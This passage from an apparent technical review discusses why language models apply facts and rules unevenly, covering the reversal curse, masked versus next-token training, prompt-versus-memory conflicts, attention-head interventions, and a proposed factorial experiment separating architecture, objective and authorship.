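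Suppose Y_(A,B) is 5 and the only alternative to A scores 0. If the attention weight from the gap to B is 0.6 in the trained order, A scores 0.6 × 5 = 3 and gets a probability of 95%. If the weight is only 0.3 in the reverse order, A scores 1.5 and still gets 82%. Learning in one order therefore helps in the other, as long as the model still attends to B.

This division depends on how the model represents word order. Absolute position encodings typically add a position vector to each token's vector, so B's value vector and the stored evidence change with B's position. Relative encodings usually affect only the attention scores. RoPE, the usual choice in current language models, rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, while ALiBi adds a bias to each score according to distance. In both cases, B's value vector is the same wherever B appears.

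Jeon and colleagues tested this by training one-layer models on pairs such as d and D, with zeros filling the rest of the sequence. In training, d always came before D, but in the test the models had to restore d when it came after D.

| Sequence length and order | Absolute encoding | RoPE | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, trained order | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| 10 tokens, reverse order | 11.5% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
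| 20 tokens, trained order | 97.8% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| 20 tokens, reverse order | 27.8% | 55.7% | 99.5% |

All the models in the table were trained with the same masked objective, so the objective cannot explain the differences between them. A one-layer next-token model scored 0% on reverse questions at every length tested. The masked objective seems to create evidence that a model can use to answer reverse questions, and the architecture affects how well the model uses it.

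These results fit Coda-Forno and colleagues' better than they may seem to. In Jeon and colleagues' account, the stored evidence for predicting A from B is one number, Y_(A,B), which the model uses wherever B appears in the sentence. Predicting B from A uses a different number, Y_(B,A). Never hiding A during training leaves Y_(A,B) untrained, and never hiding B leaves Y_(B,A) untrained, which would explain both 0% results. The one-layer theory does not explain every detail. With the three-token facts, masked language modelling worked reliably only when training hid both A and B, while masked fine-tuning could succeed to some extent whenever training sometimes hid A.

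The sequences in the letter experiment also contained no meaningful relation to reverse, so a model could succeed by connecting D to d and ignoring their order. Ignoring order would be a mistake with "femp are more dangerous than glon". Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain how a model learns that "child" is the reverse of "parent", or when it should not reverse a statement.

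Larger models showed similar patterns. After training on facts from the T-REx dataset stated in one direction, LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, scored 81.5% when tested in the reverse direction. Dream, another masked diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, scored 35.0%, and three next-token models scored at most 2.8%. The models had different pretraining, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss. One of the next-token models was a reasoning model, but answers could be no longer than 32 tokens, which left it little room to reason.

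### Keeping the loss and changing the text

Masked fine-tuning already shows that a model can keep the next-token loss and still learn to reverse facts. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) use a simpler method. They train a model on each text forwards and backwards, leaving chosen pieces such as names unreversed. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They also explain that a huge training set does not solve the problem by itself because, by Zipf's law, most facts are rare, so many will never appear in both orders.

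Backwards text gives the model practice at predicting A after B. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) train without this practice. They add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". A pretrained model with a billion parameters then answered 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on the facts alone.

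It seems odd that such empty sentences could help. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to find a simple solution, and the extra sentences change which solution is simplest. A stripped-down version with one couple shows the idea. The model has a score for each combination of input and answer:

| | Input Alice | Input Bob |
|---|---|---|
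| Answer Alice | 1 | x |
| Answer Bob | 1 | 1 |

The fact about Alice's husband requires the 1 at the bottom left, and the identity sentences require the other two 1s. No training sentence determines x, the score for the reverse connection. In Ma and colleagues' one-layer model, training favours the table with the lowest nuclear norm, a measure that is low when rows and columns repeat the same pattern. The norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, so training favours the reverse connection. Without the identity sentences, the 1s for Alice to Alice and Bob to Bob become 0, and the norm becomes 1 + |x|. This is lowest when x is 0, so the reversal curse returns.

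The proof takes the meaning of the reverse relation for granted, because it assumes the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. But the experiment is strong evidence that neither the causal mask nor the next-token loss makes reversal impossible. It also limits what we can conclude from Coda-Forno and colleagues' 0% results. Hiding A was necessary in their experiments, but a model can apparently learn the reverse without ever having to predict A from B.

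### The binding hypothesis

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) attribute more of the reversal curse to the architecture. They suspect that transformers fail at conceptual binding, which means joining everything a system knows about one thing into a single concept.

The main evidence compares two ways of presenting the same facts. In the first, each person had a single vector of their own, so the model received concepts directly. Ordinary causal transformers trained to predict the second person in each fact learned to reverse new facts well. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right answer always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.975. In the second, each person had a two-token name and shared each token with other people, as real people share first names and surnames, and accuracy was 0.0%.

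Wang and Sun propose two reasons for this:

- Inconsistency. The model recognises Tom Smith in its lower layers when it reads his name, but represents him in its upper layers when it is about to write his name. If it does not connect the two representations, it cannot combine what it learns about Tom in each role.
- Entanglement. If recognising Tom Smith and Tom Jones activates some of the same parts of the network, learning something about one also changes the representation of the other.

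The researchers propose a remedy with one part for each problem. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the representation of the next concept instead of the tokens of its name. This encourages the model to represent Tom the same way in both roles. The model could then reverse facts, but performance fell in deeper models and when more people shared each part of a name. The researchers then added a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units are active at a time, so that the representations of different names overlap less. This helped much more than widening the network. Memory layers did not help an ordinary transformer, which suggests that the inconsistency has to be fixed first.

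The remedy changes the training objective as well as the architecture, since the model no longer predicts tokens. The model still works from left to right, so the results are evidence against predicting the surface form of names more than against predicting what comes next. It also needs a lot of help from its designers, who specified where each concept's representation was and built the memory layer on the assumption that every name belongs to a different concept. That assumption would hinder learning if "Tom Smith" and "Alice's manager" were the same person.

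Giving each entity a single vector does not guarantee that a model learns reversal either. Coda-Forno and colleagues used three-token facts in which each person or thing was one token, and next-token training still scored near zero, as did Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer transformer. Wang and Sun used between 2,500 and 100,000 entities to teach reversal, trained for three million steps and reported the best test score reached during training. More data, longer training or reporting the best score might explain the difference, so their result shows that a causal transformer can learn reversal under favourable conditions, but not that names are the only obstacle.

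### From facts to principles

The reversal curse resembles the pattern in the promise experiment, because in both cases a model does better when the prompt contains the relevant information. However, a model asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son can reverse a statement but fails to retrieve the fact it needs. In the office channel, the context states that Alice made the request and Bob tried to cancel it, so the model has all the facts and must supply the rule. A failure to retrieve a name from its description is therefore not evidence about whether a model can apply a rule to facts in its context.

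The reversal curse could still affect rules if training always states the action before the condition that triggers it. Berglund and colleagues tested something close to this by fine-tuning Llama models on instructions. The models gave the required answer over 80% of the time when the instructions put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), but less than 7% of the time when the instructions put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). A model trained only on sentences like "Drop a booking when the person who requested it cancels" might likewise fail to recall the rule when Alice cancels.

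However, each of these instructions covered one arbitrary question, while a principle covers many cases. People also state and apply principles in many ways, sometimes starting with the situation and sometimes with the action. Training text may present facts about an obscure composer in only one order, but it is unlikely to do so for something as common as keeping a promise. The direction of training is therefore a less likely explanation for uneven principles than for missing facts.

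Masked training does not remove the effect of changes in wording, which relate more closely to cross-prompt consistency. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B", then taught it to answer "A's parent is whom?" and tested it on other questions about the same people.

| Question | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
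| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |

The last question has the same answer as the trained one, so the model doesn't need to predict in reverse, yet it did worse on this question than on "Who is B's child?". Similar wording seems to have helped more than the same direction. Training the model on only one form of question may have made it unusually rigid, but bidirectional attention and a masked loss did not prevent this. The researchers' remedy hides whole names at once, adds some reversed facts and trains the model on how "parent" relates to "child". It raised accuracy on the last question to only 28.1%.

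None of these studies tested whether masked training makes a model apply a principle more evenly. There is little reason to expect this for principles that people disagree about, because the many-authors argument applies to masked training too.

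## Why models use what is in the prompt differently from what is in their weights

Models that can reverse a fact in the prompt, but not one learned in training, use the two sources differently. Which source a model follows when the prompt and the weights disagree is a separate question from how much it can infer from each beyond what the text states. For example, a model might follow its weights over a false sentence in the prompt and still infer more from the prompt than from its weights.

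### When the prompt contradicts the weights

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested what models do when a prompt contradicts what is in their weights. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model that answers London has used its prompt, and one that answers Warsaw has used its weights. They paired every country with every wrong capital to make almost 63,000 prompts, and tested Pythia and GPT-2 models on them.

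The models gave the remembered answer more often when the country was common in the training text. They were also less likely to repeat a false capital from the prompt when it was a well-known city, such as Beijing, than when it was an obscure one, such as Palikir. Larger models relied more on memory, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the test on 31 transformers with up to 32 billion parameters and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or where a company has its headquarters. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often. The correlation between model size and the share of remembered answers was +0.53, where +1 would mean that every larger model relied on memory more than every smaller one.

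Part of this correlation arises because a model cannot recall a fact it never learned. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name any of the books' authors even without a false statement in the prompt. But most models above about a billion parameters can name the capitals. Four of the five pretrained-only Qwen3 models are above that size, and the correlation for capitals among the five was still +0.90. Larger models therefore seem to rely more on what they learned in training, and not only because they learned more facts.

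Post-training also changed which source the models followed, but not in a consistent direction. The table shows the change in the share of remembered answers, in percentage points.

| Kind of fact | Qwen3 | Ministral Instruct | Ministral Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athletes' sports | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Book authors | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company headquarters | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
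| Company founders | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| All | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

Ministral Instruct and Ministral Reasoning, two post-trained versions of the same Mistral model family, moved in opposite directions on capitals. These figures may not reflect how the models behave in ordinary use. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same raw text, without chat formatting, and stopped each answer after ten tokens, which left the reasoning models no room to reason.

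The wording of the question mattered even more. With the standard question, Qwen3-14B favoured the false capital on essentially every prompt. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead, it favoured the true capital 95.0% of the time. The same change raised Qwen3-32B's rate from 2.1% to 95.2%, but the much older and smaller GPT-2 models changed by only 7 to 16 points. The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of phrasing as 80 points, but its full results include the 95-point change for Qwen3-14B.

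These results are a serious problem for a purely architectural explanation. All 31 models use self-attention, yet some mostly follow the prompt and others mostly follow memory. Qwen3-14B does both, with the same attention mechanism and weights, depending on a few words in the prompt. Self-attention makes it easy to copy "London" from the prompt, but it does not determine whether the model follows the prompt or its memory.

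The training explanation accounts better for the effect of phrasing. A false statement followed by "Q:" and "A:" looks like a reading exercise, where the answer is usually in the passage. Someone who writes "of course" is usually stating common knowledge. Under the many-authors argument, a model should treat the two prompts differently. Fouilhé and colleagues did not test this interpretation, and say it remains unclear which features of language cause the variation.

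### Copying, position and persuasion

Simple copying explains some of the behaviour, especially in small models. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the false statement in the prompt to "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model still chose London about as often as before, while the largest chose it 42 percentage points less often. When the prompt stated the falsehood twice, every Pythia model followed the prompt 85% to 97% of the time.

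Other results don't fit a simple copying account. Inserting about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. When the same text came before the statement, so that the statement was right before the question, the rate was only 41%. If induction heads simply favoured recent text, the second arrangement should have produced more copying than the first. Outside the Pythia family, the unrelated text had inconsistent effects, and in one Ministral model it lowered the rate by 39 points.

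A passage that elaborated on the false claim had a more consistent effect. It made all 31 models more likely to follow the prompt, by 1 to 57 points.

How a user words a false claim also affects whether a model accepts it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,462 false claims in 19 kinds of wording on 18 models. It counted a model as persuaded only if the model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The more persuasive kinds of wording included "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language and appeals to authority. The least persuasive included "My brother believes the capital of France is London" and claims containing "might".

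Some of this is sensible, because a hedged claim or a brother's opinion is weaker evidence. But the models were also unusually easy to persuade when the user spoke as if to a small child ("Okay sweetie"), although that tone is not evidence for a claim about France. On average, larger models and instruction-tuned models followed the user's claim less. The instruction-tuning result matches what Fouilhé and colleagues found for Ministral Instruct but not for Qwen3, so even the direction of the effect may depend on how researchers measure it.

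Augenstein (2025), in the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes experiments in which her group gave models passages that contradicted fixed, changing and disputed facts. The passages shifted the models' answers most on fixed facts. This is roughly the opposite of a sensible rule, which would be to trust the prompt on matters that change, such as who holds an office, and to trust memory on matters that don't. The measure may account for some of this result, because it tracks how far the whole range of likely answers moves, and a model that starts out certain has further to move. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that the models were following the sensible rule.

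Augenstein also warns against reading too much into artificial conflicts. In a dataset of real claims and documents found by searching, the documents rarely contradicted the models' knowledge. Models also rejected their context less often than artificial tests had suggested.

### Attention heads and neurons in a conflict

Attention carries stored knowledge as well as copied text, so it does not seem to favour the prompt as such. Yu and colleagues found in-context heads, which raised the score of the city in the prompt (London), and memory heads, which raised the score of the remembered capital (Warsaw). When a memory head attends to the word "Poland" in the prompt, it retrieves information that training has associated with Poland.

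To find these heads, the researchers measured how much each one added to London's score relative to Warsaw's. They then multiplied the chosen head's value vectors by a number α. An α of 1 changes nothing, an α of 0 removes the head's contribution, and a negative α reverses it.

Suppose the memory head adds 2 to Warsaw's lead over London, and the rest of the model puts London ahead by 1. Warsaw is then ahead by 1, and if these are the only two candidates, softmax gives it a probability of 73%. With α at −0.7, the head's contribution becomes −1.4. London is then ahead by 2.4, with a probability of 92%.

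In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, changing one memory head in this way raised the share of answers taken from the prompt to 88% and cut remembered answers to 4%. Getting the model to favour remembered answers was harder. The effect also did not carry over well to other kinds of fact, which may be because the head, judging by its weights, mainly promotes geographical information.

Attention heads do not divide cleanly into these two kinds. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared a bare false statement with a coherent passage supporting the same falsehood. They took the four heads in a Gemma model whose removal most changed the probability of the prompt's answer after the bare statement. After the passage, two of the four had the opposite effect when removed. Removing one of these two changed the probability by 13 points in one direction after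 the bare statement and by 17 points in the other direction after the passage.

Interventions on several attention heads could also interfere with each other. With the passage in the prompt, the model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Each head's output depends on the output of earlier layers, so changing an early head can also change what a later head does.

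Li and colleagues got round this by running each model twice. In the first run they recorded the outputs of a few heads that had worked consistently across different kinds of conflict, and in the second they added scaled copies of those outputs. This almost completely reversed the models' preference for the prompt, even when the prompt contained a persuasive passage. The method involves no further training, so the same weights can support either preference. Li and colleagues also argue mathematically, for a simplified model, that ordinary training encourages heads that handle information from both the prompt and the weights.

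Feed-forward layers also have some influence on copying from the prompt. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, studied entropy neurons, a small group of units that affect how spread out the model's probabilities are more than which token is most likely. They fixed 12 of these neurons in the last layer of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, at their average activity. The model then copied from the prompt slightly more often, which suggests that the neurons normally restrain copying.

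The effect was small. Of the answers that had come from memory, 0.4% changed to match the prompt, compared with 0.2% for randomly chosen neurons. Of the answers that had matched neither source, 2.5% changed to match the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. This is evidence that feed-forward layers help regulate copying, but these neurons cannot explain swings of 95 points.

Facts within the weights can also conflict. This is closer to the problem of consistency across prompts, because the prompt supplies no answer and the model has to produce one from its weights. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on short biographies of 2,000 fictional people. For half of these people, the training text contained a second version of the biography that named a different university or employer. The researchers compared each model with one trained on the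 same people without the contradictions.

Both versions of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, became steadily more certain of an answer until about layer 40. After that, the version with contradictory training became uncertain again, while the other continued towards a single answer. The other three models tested showed the same pattern. Pham and colleagues found no general mechanism for resolving such conflicts, and they suggest that separate parts of the network store the competing facts. If so, training on text by people who disagree would leave both answers stored in the model, and small differences between prompts could determine which one it gives.

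### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

A model that follows its prompt over its weights when the two conflict is not necessarily good at drawing conclusions from the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared how well a model draws conclusions from each source in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then asked questions whose answers followed from the documents but did not appear in them.

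The researchers used invented people and nonsense words so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. They made their largest dataset realistic by basing it on 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and then replacing the words. Dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes".

| Inference | Example | Fine-tuning compared with the prompt |
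|---|---|---|
| Reversal, invented celebrities | from a description to the name | near zero, against almost perfect |
| Reversal, unconnected comparisons | from "femp are more dangerous than glon" to "glon are less dangerous than femp" | prompt better, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogism, unconnected examples | all troff are glon and all glon are yomp, so all troff are yomp | above chance, against much better |
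| Reversal within the body of knowledge | from "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds" | above chance, against substantially better |
| Little-known category | the documents state only which larger category it belongs to | difficult for both, with almost no gain from the prompt |

In most cases, models could infer more from facts in the prompt than from facts learned through fine-tuning, but the size of this advantage varied widely. When the documents gave only one fact about a category, putting it in the prompt hardly helped. Fine-tuned models could also reverse some facts that belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts can help too. If the training documents also mention that eagles have wings, for example, a model may connect eagles with birds even if it cannot reverse "birds include eagles".

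Architecture and training could each explain why the model does better with the documents in the prompt. When they are there, attention can draw on "all troff are glon" and "all glon are yomp" as the model answers. After fine-tuning, the question mentions only troff and yomp, so the model has to recall both sentences from its weights. But fine-tuning also trained the model only to predict those sentences, not to work out what follows from them. The experiment compares two ways of using the same transformer, so it cannot separate these explanations.

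Changing the training data can overcome this limitation. The researchers put the documents in a prompt, asked a model to write out what followed from them, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. A model trained on this larger set often did better than one that had the documents in its prompt. The facts, the architecture and the method of prediction were the same, but the training text now spelled out the conclusions, so the model could give them without having the documents in its prompt.

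The main tests used one model, which Google has since replaced several times. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts confused the model. They could do this because many documents repeated the same facts. Fine-tuning for a few hundred steps on a small collection is also very different from pretraining, where a fact may recur in many settings over a much longer period.

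### Reasoning over stored knowledge

Anyone who writes out the conclusions in advance has to guess which ones a model will need. The alternative is to have the model work them out when it gets a question. In psychology, latent learning means picking up information that doesn't help with the present task but may help with a later one. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, use "latent generalization" to mean answering questions whose answers the training text implies but does not state.

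They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash in three stages:

1. The model learned new facts from documents in the style of the nonsense categories.
2. It learned from a few examples how to reason about stored facts, by recalling what it knew about a subject, questioning itself and checking possible answers.
3. It practised on further questions, and training rewarded it for correct answers.

In the first stage, the model also read documents about a second body of knowledge, with different names and partly different properties, but the researchers never had it practise reasoning about them. Its results on this second body of knowledge show whether it had learned a general way of using stored facts or only the answers to a familiar set of questions.

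Reasoning helped on both sets. On syllogisms in the familiar set, the model trained to reason did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt, and on the held-back set it kept most of its advantage over fine-tuning. Adding written-out conclusions to the training data helped only on the set those conclusions covered, and was no better than plain fine-tuning on the held-back set. The fine-tuned models got similar practice without reasoning, so the improvement did not come from the rewards alone.

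Reasoning works here by copying stored facts into the context. The model writes "all troff are glon" from memory, then writes a stored fact about glon, and attention can then use both sentences. A transformer's ability to use its context can therefore make its stored knowledge more useful, as long as it recalls the right sentences.

This method was limited on strict reversals, where no other facts can lead the model to the answer. The model learned that a named celebrity was a free-diver who had swum with the mythical Kraken, then had to produce the name from the description. Plain fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts. The reasoning model proposed one name after another, recalled each person's description and stopped when one matched. Each check went from name to description, the direction the model had learned, so it never reversed a fact.

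This raised its accuracy well above that of fine-tuning, but putting the documents in the prompt still worked best by far. The model sometimes recalled a description incorrectly or never generated the right name. The researchers had also made the search easier by training the model to produce random names from the 120 in the dataset, so that the right one could at least come up as a candidate. Searching through everyone a model has read about would be much harder.

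Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that the transformer architecture and next-token training together cause the remaining gap by producing rigid associations from a cue to an answer. This is a hypothesis, because they changed how the model used its knowledge but did not compare architectures or training objectives.

The results suggest why reasoning might help a model apply principles in some cases and not in others. An assistant that recalls who may release a promise can apply that rule to Bob's message, but one that never thinks of the rule may reason at length about the message and still cancel the room. The experiments tested facts, not rules of conduct, so they don't show how often either would happen.

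### Joining facts from separate documents

Models can also learn more than the individual statements in their training text. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". One document might give its distance from Sydney, and another its distance from a different city. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added small errors to the distances.

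No training document said that City 50337 was Paris, and no single distance was enough to establish it. But when the researchers asked for the city's name without including any of the distances in the prompt, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average across five such cities. It could also use what it had inferred to choose between the typical foods of the city's country and neighbouring countries, giving the right food a probability of 57%.

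In another task, models trained on examples that each contained one coin flip could often show some knowledge of whether the coin was biased. Distinguishing a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined many training examples. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write its definition, such as "x + 14".

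The models could also work backwards from an output to an input, though they had been trained only in the opposite direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because models already know from pretraining how to invert simple functions. Pretraining provides no similar link between an invented celebrity's name and her film.

On these tasks, fine-tuning worked better than putting examples in the prompt, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found. With up to 200 examples in the prompt, and without writing out its reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities or the coins' biases.

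The two studies test different skills. A syllogism requires a model to find and combine two sentences, which is easy when both are in the prompt. Locating a city from noisy distances requires combining many weak clues. This is difficult to do while producing a single answer, but training can do it gradually. The prompts also contained far fewer examples than the fine-tuning data, although going from 10 examples to 200 barely helped. Treutlein and colleagues had chosen the tasks to show what fine-tuning could do and had not tried to improve the prompts. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 made better use of the prompts than GPT-3.5. The results therefore show that prompts do not always support wider inference, but they do not rule out that prompts usually do.

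This ability was unreliable. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of the question, and models struggled with more complicated functions. They did even worse when nothing in the text labelled what they had to infer. In one task, each document gave three input-output pairs from one of two functions, without naming either function. Models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. They were poor at identifying the pair of functions, though better than chance.

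Later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns using facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples of behaviour. It also reviews evidence that a model trained to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour when asked. In other experiments it reviews, models learned more from sources whose claims the rest of the training data had confirmed than from sources whose claims it had contradicted. These models had learned something like a rule about which sources to believe, and they applied it to new statements.

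A model would also have to infer a principle about promises from many separate texts. Each story about a broken or cancelled promise would be one clue, like each distance from City 50337. But the distances all described one fixed place, and every document used its label. Stories about promises rarely state which rule the characters are following, and different writers may have different rules in mind. Treutlein and colleagues expect irrelevant and varied text to make such inferences harder during pretraining, although they also think the greater variety could help.

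## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most experiments that train models from scratch change one suspected cause at a time and measure in-context learning or recall of facts. To test the explanations directly, researchers would need to change several causes together and measure how evenly a model applies a rule.

The experiment would vary the architecture (attention or a state-space model), the objective (next-token or masked training) and the authorship of the text (one consistent author, or many who disagree). Training every combination gives eight kinds of model. This factorial design also shows whether one factor's effect depends on another. If attention widens the gap between the two kinds of consistency only when authors disagree, an experiment that compares architectures on one author's text would miss the effect.

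### Studies that cross two factors

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) came closest in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They trained six transformers with 4.8 or 11 billion parameters, combining each of three attention patterns with either masked training or a form of next-token training. One pattern was the causal mask, and the other two let a model read its prompt in both directions. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on many tasks written as prompts.

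The effect of the pretraining objective depended on the attention mask. After fine-tuning, masked pretraining produced the best model when a separate part of the network read the prompt in both directions, but one of the worst when the model had a causal mask. Before fine-tuning, the model with a causal mask and next-token training scored best, but that comparison left out the models with masked pretraining because they could not yet answer prompts properly. All six models used attention and learned from the same text, and the tests measured accuracy, not agreement between answers.

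*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) compares next-token and masked training in transformers of the same shape, using each method on language addressed to children and on language addressed to adults. It includes no model without attention, and the two kinds of text do not differ in how much their authors disagree.

### Text with one rule or two

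The test needs a rule that appears in no other training text. Suppose people in an invented harbour reserve a boat by tying a blue cord to it. Under the first rule, whoever tied the cord decides who may take the boat until the second tide, and the harbour master decides after that. Under the second rule, the harbour master decides until the second tide, and whoever tied the cord decides after that.

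In the one-author text, every document follows the first rule. In the many-author text, half the authors follow the first rule and half follow the second, and each author keeps to one rule throughout a document. All the authors make mistakes in 5% of their answers. A program should work out each answer before a language model writes the wording, because a model writing without fixed answers might add unintended opinions. The rest of the training text should be the same for every model and never mention cords.

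The one-author text is also easier to predict, which could affect the results. To control for this, a third set of documents would use both rules equally often but switch between them at random within each document. Disagreement would be as common as in the many-author text, but earlier answers would not help predict later ones. If mixed authorship explains the pattern, within-context consistency should be lower with this text.

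### Measuring the two kinds of consistency

Each test uses a pair of cases that differ only in how many tides have passed. In both, Ines tied the cord and says that Tom may take the boat, but the harbour master says that he may not.

| May Tom take the boat? | First rule | Second rule | "Whoever tied the cord decides" | "The harbour master decides" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tide has passed | yes | no | yes | no |
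| Three tides have passed | no | yes | yes | no |

A model passes if either the first or the second rule accounts for both its answers. A model that gives the same answer twice always fails, and one that guesses passes half the time. If the same person speaks last in both cases, a model that always sides with the last speaker also fails.

Researchers would measure within-context consistency by asking about the second case with the first case and the model's answer still in the context, and cross-prompt consistency by asking about each case in a fresh context. The gap is the within-context pass rate minus the cross-prompt pass rate. Both measures should use pairs of differently worded questions. Otherwise, paraphrasing would lower only the cross-prompt score.

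The pass rates should come from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". When authors are evenly split, always taking the more probable answer would make a tiny preference for one rule look like perfect consistency. On the one-author text, only the first rule is right, so accuracy matters too.

Responses to misleading statements should be scored separately. Suppose a passing sailor says that the harbour master always decides. If the model continues the story as though he were right, its output is consistent with the context but breaks the rule. The claim has to come from a character, and the training text has to include characters who get the rule wrong. If the narrator made the claim, a model trained on many authors could reasonably treat it as evidence of the author's rule.

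### What each explanation predicts

If each author follows their rule 95% of the time, a perfect predictor trained on the many-author text would pass 90.5% of pairs within a context and 50% across fresh contexts, a gap of about 40 points. A perfect predictor trained on the one-author text would pass 90.5% of both. These figures would be the same for either architecture and either objective.

| Explanation | State-space model instead of attention | Masked instead of next-token training | One author instead of many | Post-training on the rule |
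|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | gap shrinks | little change | gap remains | helps less in models with attention |
| Next-token training itself | little change | gap shrinks | gap remains under next-token training | no clear prediction |
| Mixed authorship | little change | gap remains | gap nearly disappears | gap shrinks if training favours one rule |
| Post-training | little lasting change | little lasting change | little lasting change | gap shrinks in every kind of model |

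The main test between mixed authorship and next-token training itself is whether masked training shrinks the gap.

### A worked example

Suppose that the four kinds of model trained on the many-author text had these gaps, in percentage points. The numbers are invented.

| | Next-token training | Masked training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 40 | 15 |
| State-space model | 35 | 12 |

Attention widens the gap by 5 points under next-token training and by 3 under masked training, so its average effect is 4 points. Next-token training widens it by 25 points with attention and by 23 with a state-space model, an average of 24. The interaction is 2 points, the difference between attention's effect under next-token training and under masked training.

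Attention would then be at most a minor cause. Mixed authorship alone would also be a poor explanation, because it predicts a gap of about 40 points in all four models. But before crediting masked training with making models more principled, researchers would have to look at the two scores behind each gap. A gap of 15 could come from either of these results:

| | Within-context consistency | Cross-prompt consistency | Gap |
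|---|---|---|---|
| More even use of a rule | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| Less use of the context | 65% | 50% | 15 |

Only the top row is an improvement. In the bottom row, the model applies the rules no more consistently across prompts than if it were guessing, and it follows its own earlier answer less reliably than before.

The bottom row is also more likely on this text. To reach 75% across fresh contexts, a model would have to favour one rule about 85% of the time, even though the authors are evenly split. That would raise its average loss on a first answer from 0.69 to about 1.0. A model could still do this if training found a simple solution before an accurate one, so researchers would need to measure both scores.

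If the same kinds of model had almost no gap after training on one author's text, mixed authorship would be the likely cause of the remaining gaps of 15 and 12 points.

### The causal mask as a confound

An ordinary state-space model reads from left to right, so it cannot use the words after a hidden token to restore it. Singh, Ostapenko and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuMamba*, solved this by running one Mamba-2 layer forwards through the text and another backwards, then adding their outputs at each position:

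h_i = h_i(forward) + h_i(backward)

This 1.3-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 21.4 on held-out text, compared with 22.7 for a transformer trained the same way. State-space models can therefore learn well from masked training. The study compares architectures only under the masked objective and does not test authorship or consistency.

With this design, training objective would be confounded with reading direction in the state-space models, as it is in transformers, because the masked models would read in both directions and the next-token models in only one. The 24-point effect in the worked example could come from either factor. Matching the models on width, depth and number of heads, as *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) does, or on training compute, as *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does, doesn't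 remove the confound.

Reading direction can have a large effect on how sensitive a model is to prompt order. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave models a passage, a question and four possible answers. On average, 21 transformers with causal masks scored 14.7 points lower when the passage came last. FalconMamba, a state-space model, scored 18.5 points lower. Dream, a masked diffusion transformer that reads in both directions, showed almost no difference. When the passage comes last, a model that reads in one direction processes the options before it has seen the passage and can't revise that processing afterwards.

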